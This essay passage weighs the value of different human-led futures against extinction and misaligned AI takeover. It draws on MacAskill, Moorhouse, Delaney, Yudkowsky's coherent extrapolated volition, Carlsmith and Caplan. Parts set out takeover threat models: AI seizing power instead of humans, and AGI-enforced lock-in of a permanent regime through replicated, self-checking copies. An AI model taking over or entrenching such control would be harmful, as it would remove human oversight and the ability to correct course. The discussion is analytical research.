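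In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi examined the stronger claim that the best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times better than the rest, and ended up agnostic. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same, which counts against the claim. In their straw polls, most people also refused a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi warn that the claim doesn't follow from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, because what matters is how future people are *likely* to use their resources. Almost no possible arrangements of matter are cars, for example, but General Motors still makes cars. Someone can be agnostic about the factor of a thousand and still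 think that most uses would be less than half as good as the best.

A fussy view rates nearly every future as poor, but that alone doesn't make human-led futures differ greatly in expected value. Suppose a near-best future is worth 1, any other human-led future is worth 0.01, and extinction is worth 0. If one's own side has a 10% chance of reaching a near-best future and the rival has a 2% chance, their futures are worth 0.109 and 0.030 on average, so the rival's victory loses 73% as much value as extinction would. If the rival's chance is 9%, its victory loses only 9% as much. So on fussy views, the loss depends almost entirely on whether one side is several times more likely than the other to reach a near-best future. That depends partly on whether their values would converge and whether groups that still disagreed could trade, which Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise*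 discusses.

Bounded views put a ceiling on value. As the previous section explained, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe probably makes little practical difference. For a bounded view to be easygoing, its ceiling must therefore be fairly low and apply only to the difference humanity makes. It must also combine good and bad things in a particular way.

One way to value a future is to score its good and bad things separately, each with its own limit, and then add the two scores. Suppose that a wonderful society around a single star gets halfway to the upper limit, and that the same amount of bad things gets halfway to an equally distant lower limit. A civilisation that spans 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things then has a whole star's worth of them, so its total value is at most half the upper limit. The same share of the world's present wealth, about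 $400 trillion, would be roughly four millionths of a cent. Two similar civilisations could therefore differ by most of the achievable value if one tolerated a few torture chambers on every settled planet and the other had abolished them.

The other way is to subtract the bad things from the good and then apply the ceiling. A future with plenty of bad in it can then still come close to the best, so human-led futures with a comfortable surplus of good are nearly equal in value. This is probably the most promising method for someone who thinks it hardly matters who leads, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has odd consequences. Suppose a million galaxies are full of bad lives, and just enough galaxies are full of good lives to balance them. That future is worth the same as extinction, but adding a single happy solar system would make it mostly great.

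A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the two authors' summary of their essay, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the tipping problem and said the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind. On such a view, two human-led futures with enormous populations differ in value only through their average wellbeing. If people under the rival's rule were 10% worse off on average, the rival's victory would lose 10% as much value as extinction would.

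But if the value of good things is capped at a low level and the disvalue of bad things has no limit, even a small chance of vast suffering can outweigh a large chance of a near-best future. MacAskill thinks the view that multiplies average wellbeing by population would probably make near-term extinction look very good in expectation, and *No Easy Eutopia* raises a similar concern about subtracting bad from good. So someone who adopts an easygoing view in order to put survival first may find that it gives them a reason not to want survival.

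### The appeal of a common-sense utopia

The main reason to resist fussy views is that some futures seem too good to gamble with. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", their name for the free and happy world on a restored Earth described in the previous section, with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They say their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but conclude that those intuitions are mistaken. MacAskill has called cases like this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism. He finds it hard to accept even a 10% chance of a similar utopia 20 times the size, though on a linear view that gamble is worth twice as much as the guaranteed utopia. He also thinks the views on which value levels off have serious problems, and says he has no positive view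 that he is excited about.

Moorhouse has also warned against reading too much into small fractions. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be wildly better than the present world, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. That probably explains some of the resistance to these numbers, but it doesn't make the gap any smaller. Anyone who accepts the fraction also has to think that a slightly better than one in 100,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of the good future. Someone who finds that absurd should reject the fraction.

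Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is torn between three views and gives them equal weight. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, for an average of 0.53. This calculation assumes that the distance between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, an assumption they find implausible. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned that should have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was.

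Other methods give very different answers. The paper compares a cautious option with a bolder one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The bolder option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Depending on the method, the bolder option is far worse than extinction, almost as good as the cautious option, or much better than the cautious one.

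The intuition about the common-sense utopia doesn't obviously support the view that it hardly matters who leads. People in that utopia can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "easygoing liberalism" for the view that abundance and individual freedom are enough for a mostly-great future. Someone with that view might not care how many galaxies people settle but could still rank an authoritarian future far below a free one. Someone who ranks the two close together has to think that abundance and contentment are enough whoever is in charge.

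### A future under the Chinese Communist Party

Oscar Delaney, who works on AI governance, applies similar ideas to the Chinese Communist Party in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, published in October 2025. He takes a fairly utilitarian approach, and says that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake should expect such a future to look considerably worse.

Delaney expects the average person in such a future to be fairly well off. He calls the current persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans deeply tragic, but thinks it would hardly affect the average across trillions of future beings, most of whom would probably be culturally Han Chinese. He thinks planners with superintelligent AI could probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. He also suggests that the Chinese Communist Party might relax its control once nobody could overthrow it, though he is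 far from confident of that.

Delaney still expects this future to miss most of the possible value. He argues that the best futures probably depend on moral ideas that few people hold today. Over recent centuries people have become more concerned about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and his impression is that most of this change began in the West. He thinks a pluralistic society is more likely to continue it than one in which a few Party leaders hold nearly all the power. He attributes this difference to the system of government more than to Chinese culture, citing Taiwan. In a civilisation that spanned the universe, he writes, the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomical.

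Delaney gives reasons to expect decent lives and slower moral progress under the Party. But the step from slower moral progress to an astronomical loss depends on a fussy view of value that he mostly takes for granted. If value were average wellbeing multiplied by a population that levels off, his own forecast of fairly high welfare would imply that the two futures are close in value.

He also assumes that present differences would last. One reader objected that the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century. Delaney replied that superintelligent AI could let leaders lock in their values unless they deliberately chose to stay open to change. Other readers doubted that the United States would remain a liberal democracy. He agreed that the risk of backsliding was very real, but thought it was better than a government that was already autocratic.

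Even if the United States stayed pluralistic, good moral ideas would have to influence whoever controlled the resources. Delaney says the schools of thought he finds most convincing, including utilitarianism and longtermism, are still very niche in the West.

The evidence that the West leads in moral innovation is thin. When a reader asked Delaney for a source for his claim that Western moral philosophy is much stronger, he said it was mostly based on his impressions. Another reader pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese philosophy that strongly resembles utilitarianism, and suggested that a nominally communist party might share the benefits of AI more equally than American company owners would. If that is right, the rival would do better on some factors and worse on others, and these differences would partly cancel out in the product model.

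In the discussion, Delaney said he was fairly confident that a US-led future would be better by his values, but quite uncertain how much better. The size of the gap affects how much risk is worth accepting to secure that future. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the best feasible value. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the whole 20% risk. Similarly, if a US-led future were worth 0.125 and a Chinese-led one 0.10, it would be worth accepting up to a 20% chance of AI takeover to get a US-led future instead of a guaranteed Chinese-led one, assuming takeover is worth nothing. If the US-led future were worth 0.102, the limit would be only about 2%, and Delaney's evidence isn't enough to show which case is closer to the truth.

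## Whether different societies' values would converge on reflection

Delaney worries that moral progress would be slow in a future under the Chinese Communist Party, but slow progress matters little if every society would eventually reach the same values. If Chinese and American leaders would come to want the same things after reflection, meaning after revising their values with more knowledge, arguments and time, then a rival's victory would do little lasting harm as long as the rival kept reflecting.

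Whether convergence supports the claim that only survival and human control matter depends on who would converge. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) sets out three possibilities, each with different implications for the comparison with AI takeover.

| Who ends up with similar values after reflection | Loss from a rival's victory | Loss from a misaligned AI takeover |
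|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody, including people from the same country | Depends more on how many people share power than on their nationality | Nearly total |
| Humans, but not AIs | Small | Nearly total |
| A large share of humans and AIs alike | Small | Perhaps much smaller than it seems |

Only the middle row fits the view that it matters enormously whether humans lead but hardly at all which humans do. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that row is less likely than the other two. If something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments, pulls minds towards the same values, it would probably pull AIs too. If nothing does, shared human nature probably constrains values too loosely for people to agree on all the questions that matter. The bottom row assumes that the AIs reflect and act on their conclusions, but an AI that had seized power might do neither.

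### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known account of reflection by a whole species is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, had thought for longer, and were more like the people they wished they were. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in one sense Fred wants box B. Fred's "volition" is what he would choose if he understood the situation better, and extrapolating it means working out that choice.

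Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a website about AI alignment, lists three ways to extrapolate what a person wants. The first is to give them more knowledge, as with Fred's boxes. The second is to have them consider more arguments. For example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is to give them more self-knowledge, along with some self-control. A person who campaigns to outlaw green shoes may believe he does it out of goodness, and change his mind when he sees how bitter he feels towards people who wear them.

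The AI would then act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It should stop people from being turned into paperclips, since nearly everyone would still want this prevented, but leave pizza toppings alone, since people would probably never agree on them. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to take less agreement to forbid an action than to require one. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that would be a decent reason for the AI not to destroy existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. By the time he published, he had come to doubt that such rules belonged in the AI's starting instructions,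 because they might make it too hard for people to adopt better ones.

If people's wishes didn't agree on anything, Yudkowsky thought the AI should shut down safely rather than force an answer. He would then let the programmers try a few other reasonable definitions of what people want, perhaps three in all. Arbital treats total disagreement as a sign that the programmers chose a silly definition, since it would be very odd if people didn't jointly want to avoid being killed by a paperclip maximiser.

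People could agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips and still disagree about almost everything that could differ between human-led futures, including how many people there should be and what kinds of minds they may create. So the proposal could work as designed, and we would still know little about whether Chinese-led and American-led futures would be equally good.

Yudkowsky suggests a way for enemies to agree on a procedure. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice would stop an atheistic American Jew in their position from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to obey the Qur'an won't work, because he would ignore it. He might accept more general advice to distrust his present self, work out what he would think if he knew more, and include everyone in the calculation.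 Yudkowsky says he would give the terrorists the same advice, so he follows it himself. Each side can expect the procedure to vindicate its own views. Arbital compares the two sides to scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it.

The thought experiment works because it starts with people who are afraid of being wrong. A commenter on the Arbital page also doubted that giving everyone an equal say was the obvious compromise. Rich people might want votes weighted by present influence, and parents of many children might want future generations counted. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

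Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of people might be kind, and that the other 80% might happily vote for a rule letting anyone with a computer create innocent beings and torture them. He called this a real possibility but refused to build a ban on it into the AI, because writing in his own list of rights would amount to taking over the world. He did accept an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted result and can only say yes or no. Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI works out what everyone would agree on, then checks whether the project's contributors would approve, based on their extrapolated wishes. If they would not, the AI tries again without those parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI shuts down.

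### Why people's values might converge

Many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about facts. A Chinese official who thinks competitive elections would bring chaos and an American who thinks they prevent abuse of power may both want peace and good government. Yudkowsky's post *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* gives a harder case, in which Sally thinks abortion is permissible and Bob opposes it because he believes that God decides what is right and forbade it in the Bible. If Bob would drop his belief about God on learning more about the universe, their dispute may not reflect any difference in basic values. A believer could argue that Sally is the one who would change her mind. But if there is a fact about whether Bob's belief is true, more knowledge should bring the two closer.

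AI could greatly help societies reflect on their values. Bostrom once compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because he suspected that human brains are barely capable of philosophy. Superintelligent advisers could point out errors that no human has noticed and give everyone the benefit of far more thinking than any person can do in a lifetime.

Another reason is that hateful wishes tend to cancel out, while benevolent ones add up. Yudkowsky notes that Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, as do Indians and Pakistanis, whereas people who love everyone want compatible things. He also expects people to share much of their moral psychology. In a passage that a LessWrong commenter quotes, he says that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with everyone else if the psychopath would, when fully informed, take a pill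 to cure his condition.

People also care about what other people want. Another commenter in the same discussion thought this was the main reason for optimism. Alice and Bob may have quite different tastes, but if part of what Alice wants is for Bob to get what *he* wants, she won't optimise the universe in a way that he finds worthless. The argument requires only that her concern for others survives reflection, which the commenter thought at least plausible for the right human.

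Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, gives a stronger reason to expect convergence. Societies that started far apart might discover the same moral truths, much as they discover the same mathematics. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely if realism is true. It could happen, for example, if having a good experience tends to make a person believe that it is good, so that everyone who tried the best experiences would recognise them. But only people who accept realism can use this argument, and they have to consider that AIs might find the same truths.

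### Why they might not

Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, takes Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile and applies it to humans. Two measures of how good a future is might agree closely on ordinary cases. If a powerful agent searches the enormous space of possible futures for the one that scores highest on the first measure, it will end up far from those cases, where the measures may no longer agree. The winning future might then do no better on the second measure than one picked at random. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

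The argument may also apply to people with similar views. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, where each faction would fill the galaxies with something the others thought nearly worthless. He also points out that some of his friends would be fine with futures that Yudkowsky counts as ruined, such as a single wonderful experience repeated forever. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith cites, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a stretch of track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

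Carlsmith says the argument that value is fragile isn't airtight, and he thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would. But he objects that people who expect humans to converge make a convenient assumption without defending it. He also thinks much of the problem comes from imagining one agent with total control, since people with different values have always relied partly on checks and balances.

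A LessWrong post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, makes a similar point about ideology. If you know that someone is a Marxist, a libertarian or a fundamentalist Christian, you can predict very little about whether they are polite, more about how they vote, and more still about how they would redesign the universe. So the further an AI extrapolated people's wishes, the less those wishes would agree, and the post suggests finding the agreement before extrapolating. A reply that appears to come from Yudkowsky says the AI would ask how people react to concrete situations they expect to live in, which would remove most of the ideological fantasy. That is a good answer about how people would want to live, but it is less reassuring about distant galaxies, which people could fill with beings quite unlike themselves.

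Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so the present closeness of their values is weak evidence that they would converge. Small differences could grow with reflection, just as two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres but nearly three kilometres apart after 100 miles. This divergence matters more if the range of very good futures is narrow, and on the fussy views from the previous section it is tiny. Future people will also be able to change their own minds and bodies, and to choose among AI advisers with different personalities, which gives their values many more ways to diverge.

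People agree as much as they do today partly because of scarcity. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ideals can work together to spread them. Someone who wants everyone to have as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences will both support curing malaria. With enough technology, the first might move towards a world of undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly have preferences.

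Pressure to conform also produces agreement. In the 19th century the Mormon church treated polygamy as a defining practice, until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the church's president said he had received a revelation that the practice should end, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A society that had beaten all its rivals would face no such pressure from outside.

Anti-realists, who reject mind-independent moral truths, have the least reason to expect full convergence. To converge fully, even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would also have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which of countless unfamiliar experiences is best. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give gut feelings against simple principles and how far to move from their starting views. Correcting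 mistakes doesn't settle any of these questions.

Shared human psychology doesn't guarantee convergence either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that discredit them, which would call for drastic revisions. If people share certain values because of evolution, reflection could lead them to reject those same values.

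Even if people converged on the truth, they might not act on it, just as many people accept that they should give more to charity but don't. For Moorhouse and MacAskill, convergence must be widespread, accurate and motivating, meaning that most people with power reach the right view about what makes a future good and care enough to pursue it. They think that if realism is true, the right view may well strike most people as alien. Like the immortal dictator described earlier, people might then avoid learning it, or learn it and not care.

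All of this makes near-perfect agreement unlikely, but it doesn't show that Americans would diverge more from Chinese people than from other Americans. If small differences in starting point lead to enormous differences later, an American who cares about the far future has reason to worry about other Americans' values too.

### Trade between people who still disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is partial convergence followed by trade. Perhaps only a minority, which could be as small as one person in a million, would come to hold the right values and want to act on them, but the others might have little use for most of what that minority wants. MacAskill's summary for Forethought, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives the example of environmentalists who want to preserve nature and utilitarians who want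 to spread joy as far as possible. If the environmentalists had the Earth and the utilitarians had the distant galaxies, both would get nearly everything they want.

Future conditions could make such deals easier. Superintelligent AIs might write unbreakable contracts and could search for bargains with almost no effort. If most people were merely indifferent to the welfare of digital minds, the few who cared could pay the rest to treat those minds well. Groups could also look for goods that satisfy both sides. For example, a society whose members are both blissful and wise could please both hedonists and people who think wisdom matters most.

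Trade works much less well between groups that all want as many resources as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie can gain more from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, although Bob's values look more like hers. Similarly, two governments that both want to fill the galaxies with their own civilisation may have less to offer each other than either has to offer people who would be happy on Earth.

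Without gains from trade, the result depends on what share of resources people with the right view start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who want ever more resources as in the whole population. So if one person in 100 is altruistic and resources are spread evenly, altruists would control about a tenth of that group's resources, and some of them would still be wrong about what is good. Getting richer may not help much. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return.

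In an earlier book, MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The possibility of trade raised his estimate to around 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. This estimate leaves out the risk of suffering on a vast scale, which he calls a big caveat.

### Threats and the 1% example

The same ability to bargain lets people make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they own to people who make them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked deeply into threats. There is little public writing on them, partly because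 learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

How much damage threats would do depends on which moral view is right. The table gives Moorhouse and MacAskill's assessment of the prospects for a mostly-great future through trade.

| If the correct view says that | Some threats carried out | All such threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, bad things are subtracted from good ones first, and bad things don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
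| The same, but bad things weigh much more | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad things count separately | Unlikely, and the future may be worse than extinction | Much more hopeful |
| Value has no ceiling | Uncertain at best | Still doubtful, unless the view is easy to combine with others |

A small minority could do enormous harm under badly designed bargaining rules. Bostrom has proposed a "parliamentary model" for people unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, where they negotiate and can spend most of their influence on the issues they care about most. Yudkowsky liked the idea as a way to combine people's extrapolated wishes, since a few committed vegans could then protect animals from an indifferent majority. But in Bostrom's original version, a lottery makes one participant dictator if negotiations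 fail. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credited Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this lottery makes such harm possible.

Suppose 1% of people truly want to create hell for everyone except themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad for the others as heaven would be good. Count heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and hell as −100. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

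which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore rather let the 1% have every resource in the universe, on condition that there is no hell, than take their chances with the lottery. In general, a group can demand everything if its share of the population is more than 1/(1 + *h*), where *h* is how many times worse hell is than heaven is good. With *h* at 100, the threshold is about 0.99%. A group half that size could still demand about half of the future, because the lottery would then be worth only about 0.5 to everyone else.

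The others would concede at most this much, and they might concede less if they bargained well. But the same problem would arise if, instead of a lottery, everyone got an equal share of the universe to use as they liked, provided that hell took no more resources to build than heaven. Refusing on principle to give in to blackmail wouldn't help, because these people would create hell even if nobody offered them anything to stop. A starting point that rules out hell whatever happens in the negotiations would help.

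Yudkowsky agreed that the example was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to build the system.

Nobody knows what share of people would want hell for others after reflection, and it could be far below 1%. But the same lottery applies if one randomly chosen person rules the world forever. On the numbers above, 99 of every 100 such rulers would create heaven, yet the average outcome would be slightly worse than extinction. If one person in 1,000 wanted hell, the average would be about 0.9.

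### A single ruler or party

MacAskill was surprised by how many people thought that even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of a near-best future. He writes in the Forethought summary that some of them held this view despite being fairly anti-realist about ethics. They assumed the ruler would reflect, reach good conclusions and act on them.

Rulers may see no reason to reflect on their values. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. A ruler could use superintelligent advisers the same way, asking how to apply a religion or a party doctrine but never whether it was true. Other people also set such questions aside in private life. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would see no reason to favour their partner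 over a stranger. Most people would buy the present anyway. A ruler might also find the conclusions of such reflection incomprehensible, as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE would if someone tried to explain the importance of online privacy.

A ruler who did want to reflect could still go wrong. An AI looking for arguments the ruler will accept may find false but extremely persuasive ones, and the people around a dictator have little incentive to object. One LessWrong commenter on Carlsmith's essay said they wouldn't trust even themselves with unlimited power, because power corrupts and they only knew how to reflect as part of a social process among equals. Another thought that people learn morality partly from knowing that they could be the next to suffer. These are intuitions rather than evidence, but they fit Yudkowsky's proposal, which extrapolates what people would want if they had grown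 up *together*.

It is hard to see who could make a dictator reflect. The people who build and run the AI control the safeguards in coherent extrapolated volition, and in a dictatorship those people work for the dictator. A Last Judge appointed by the ruler is no check on the ruler, and a vote among contributors doesn't help if the ruler is the main contributor. The best chance probably comes earlier, while the future ruler still needs something from rivals and colleagues, who could demand a binding commitment to reflect in return for their cooperation. A ruler who feared being wrong might even welcome it.

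A ruling party might do better than one person because it contains more points of view. Suppose one person in 1,000 would end up with the right values. A ruler chosen at random would have a 0.1% chance of being one of them, and a committee of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of including one. A country of 300 million people would contain about 300,000. If value has no ceiling and trade is impossible, the number of people in power makes no difference on average, because people with the right values would control an expected thousandth of the resources in each case. The advantage of sharing power widely comes from trade, which could let a tiny minority get most of what it wants, but only if it has something to bargain with. Rulers also aren't a random sample, since people who fight their way to the top may care more about power than most.

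Elections don't guarantee such deals, because a majority can ban things that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. MacAskill draws an analogy with MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised even though, from a hedonist's point of view, they may be the best goods money can buy.

Even if all societies that reflected would reach the same good values, some could be more likely to reflect than others. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a future shaped by reflection is worth 1, and any other human-led future is worth 0.2. If a free society had a 60% chance of reflecting and a one-party state had a 40% chance, their futures would be worth 0.68 and 0.52 on average. Replacing the free society with the one-party state would then lose about 24% as much value as extinction would. These figures are invented, but convergence would make the gap small only if a one-party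 state were nearly as likely to reflect as a free society.

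## Futures as bad as extinction or worse

Bad rulers do less lasting harm if they can change their minds or be replaced. Some human-led futures may allow neither. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) calls such a future an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

People who worry about futures as bad as extinction, or worse, mostly have in mind permanent totalitarian rule or suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Longtermists call the latter a suffering risk, or s-risk. A single tyrant could bring about both, but either could happen without the other.

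### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined permanent tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He uses "totalitarian" for regimes that try to remake human nature, such as Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. Ordinary authoritarian regimes demand less of their subjects and have been much more durable. He cites estimates of about 20 million civilian deaths under the Soviets, 25 million under the Nazis and 65 million under Mao.

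The worst of this was fairly short. The Nazis lost power after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became far less murderous once Stalin and Mao had died. Caplan leans towards thinking that the world was lucky, rather than that such regimes are bound to be short-lived. Only military defeat removed Hitler, whose generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was very secure even while millions of their subjects were starving. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

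The Soviet and Chinese regimes both softened when new leaders took over. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. Gorbachev began modest reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union fell apart. Caplan thinks hardliners could have prevented much of this. The Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, could have refused to consider reformers, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

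New leaders tended to be less committed partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and high officials could see this best. A regime can hide this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from other countries, and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no neighbours for its people to envy and no rivals to fall behind, so it could let science and the economy stagnate. A few totalitarian blocs, as in Orwell's *1984*, could avoid the dilemma nearly as well, provided none of them liberalised and made the others look bad.

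Caplan's evidence is thin, as he says himself. The collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that he treats it as a single observation. But his account does identify what a tyranny would need to do to last: secure the succession, keep its own officials loyal, contain revolt, and either defeat its rivals or keep them out.

### How AI could remove the weak points

Caplan wrote before modern AI and expected brain scans, genetic screening and life extension to help dictators. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a more direct method, which MacAskill summarises for Forethought. It relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It could proceed in four steps:

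1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AGI power over the country, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time and use it to check whether the working copies have drifted.

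MacAskill compares the fourth step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton when judges disagree about the US Constitution. The method solves the succession problem because the enforcer never dies and its successors are copies of it.

A ruler could also avoid succession by living indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would supposedly prevent disloyalty among officials too, but that seems doubtful in Stalin's case. He had many of his closest colleagues killed, and his copies would presumably be as willing to kill theirs. A ruler would do better to choose servants without ambitions.

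Revolt was already a small danger to totalitarian regimes. Caplan thinks better surveillance would add little to their lifespan, because the serious threat came from secret sceptics inside the party. AI could remove both threats. Most future minds may be artificial, so their makers could choose what those minds want. MacAskill thinks the people of a dictatorship built after AGI would probably support their leader sincerely, because they had been designed to, so the leader would not need to spy on them.

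A government with a small lead in AI might gain overwhelming superiority over its rivals if AI greatly speeds up AI development. Caplan doubted that any country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long enough to dominate the world. But if future technology makes territory much easier to defend than to attack, a tyranny could hold its share of the world, or of the galaxy, however many free societies existed elsewhere.

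A regime wouldn't need all this at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. A regime with a constant 10% risk in each period has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

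Every mechanism described so far assumes that the AIs reliably do what the ruler wants. If they don't, the ruler may lose power to them in a misaligned takeover. So permanent tyranny is mainly a danger in worlds where someone has learned to control advanced AI. In the expected value formula, it lowers the value of the 1 − *p* branch, where humans stay in charge.

Lock-in could also preserve good things. MacAskill suggests that if the United States reaches superintelligence first and AIs enforce institutions based on some of the American founders' liberal values, those values might last for an extremely long time. But he worries that even a well-meaning society might end moral progress by designing its successors to share its current moral views.

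### Whether a secure tyranny would ease

One reply is that rulers repress people because they fear losing power, and could relax if nobody could overthrow them. For example, if small drones could instantly disable anyone who started a violent uprising, the police would have less reason to care what people said. This is the main reason to hope that a permanent dictatorship, in China or anywhere else, would be milder than dictatorships are today.

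Caplan's history partly supports this. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so staying in power evidently took far less violence than Stalin had used. But Caplan thinks the main purpose of Stalin's extra violence was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the regime, and a ruler who wants that has a motive for brutality however secure he is. Stalin and Mao did their worst when nobody could challenge them. Their successors eased the repression, and a ruler who lived forever would have no successor to do so.

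The reply works better for authoritarian rulers who mainly want to stay in office. They have less reason to hurt people once they feel safe, and Caplan says many such governments already give their citizens reasonable prosperity and happiness. But rulers have often kept controls they no longer needed, and few ever believe they are perfectly safe.

A stronger reply is that the best methods for making tyranny permanent would also make it less painful. Caplan notes that drugs or genetic engineering could produce a docile population that wanted to do as the government asked, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Designing citizens to love their leader would have a similar effect. The EA Forum's summary of Ord's categories calls a dystopia "desired" if most of its inhabitants want it and "enforced" if only some do. A desired dystopia could be worth much more than extinction if happiness is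 all that matters, but it might be worth almost nothing if freedom is essential to a good life.

This reply is fairly convincing about the typical person in a permanent dictatorship, but it doesn't rule out much worse cases. Past tyrants needed workers and soldiers, which gave them some reason to keep people alive and healthy. A ruler with AIs to do the work would have no such reason, so people's lives would depend almost entirely on what the ruler wanted for them.

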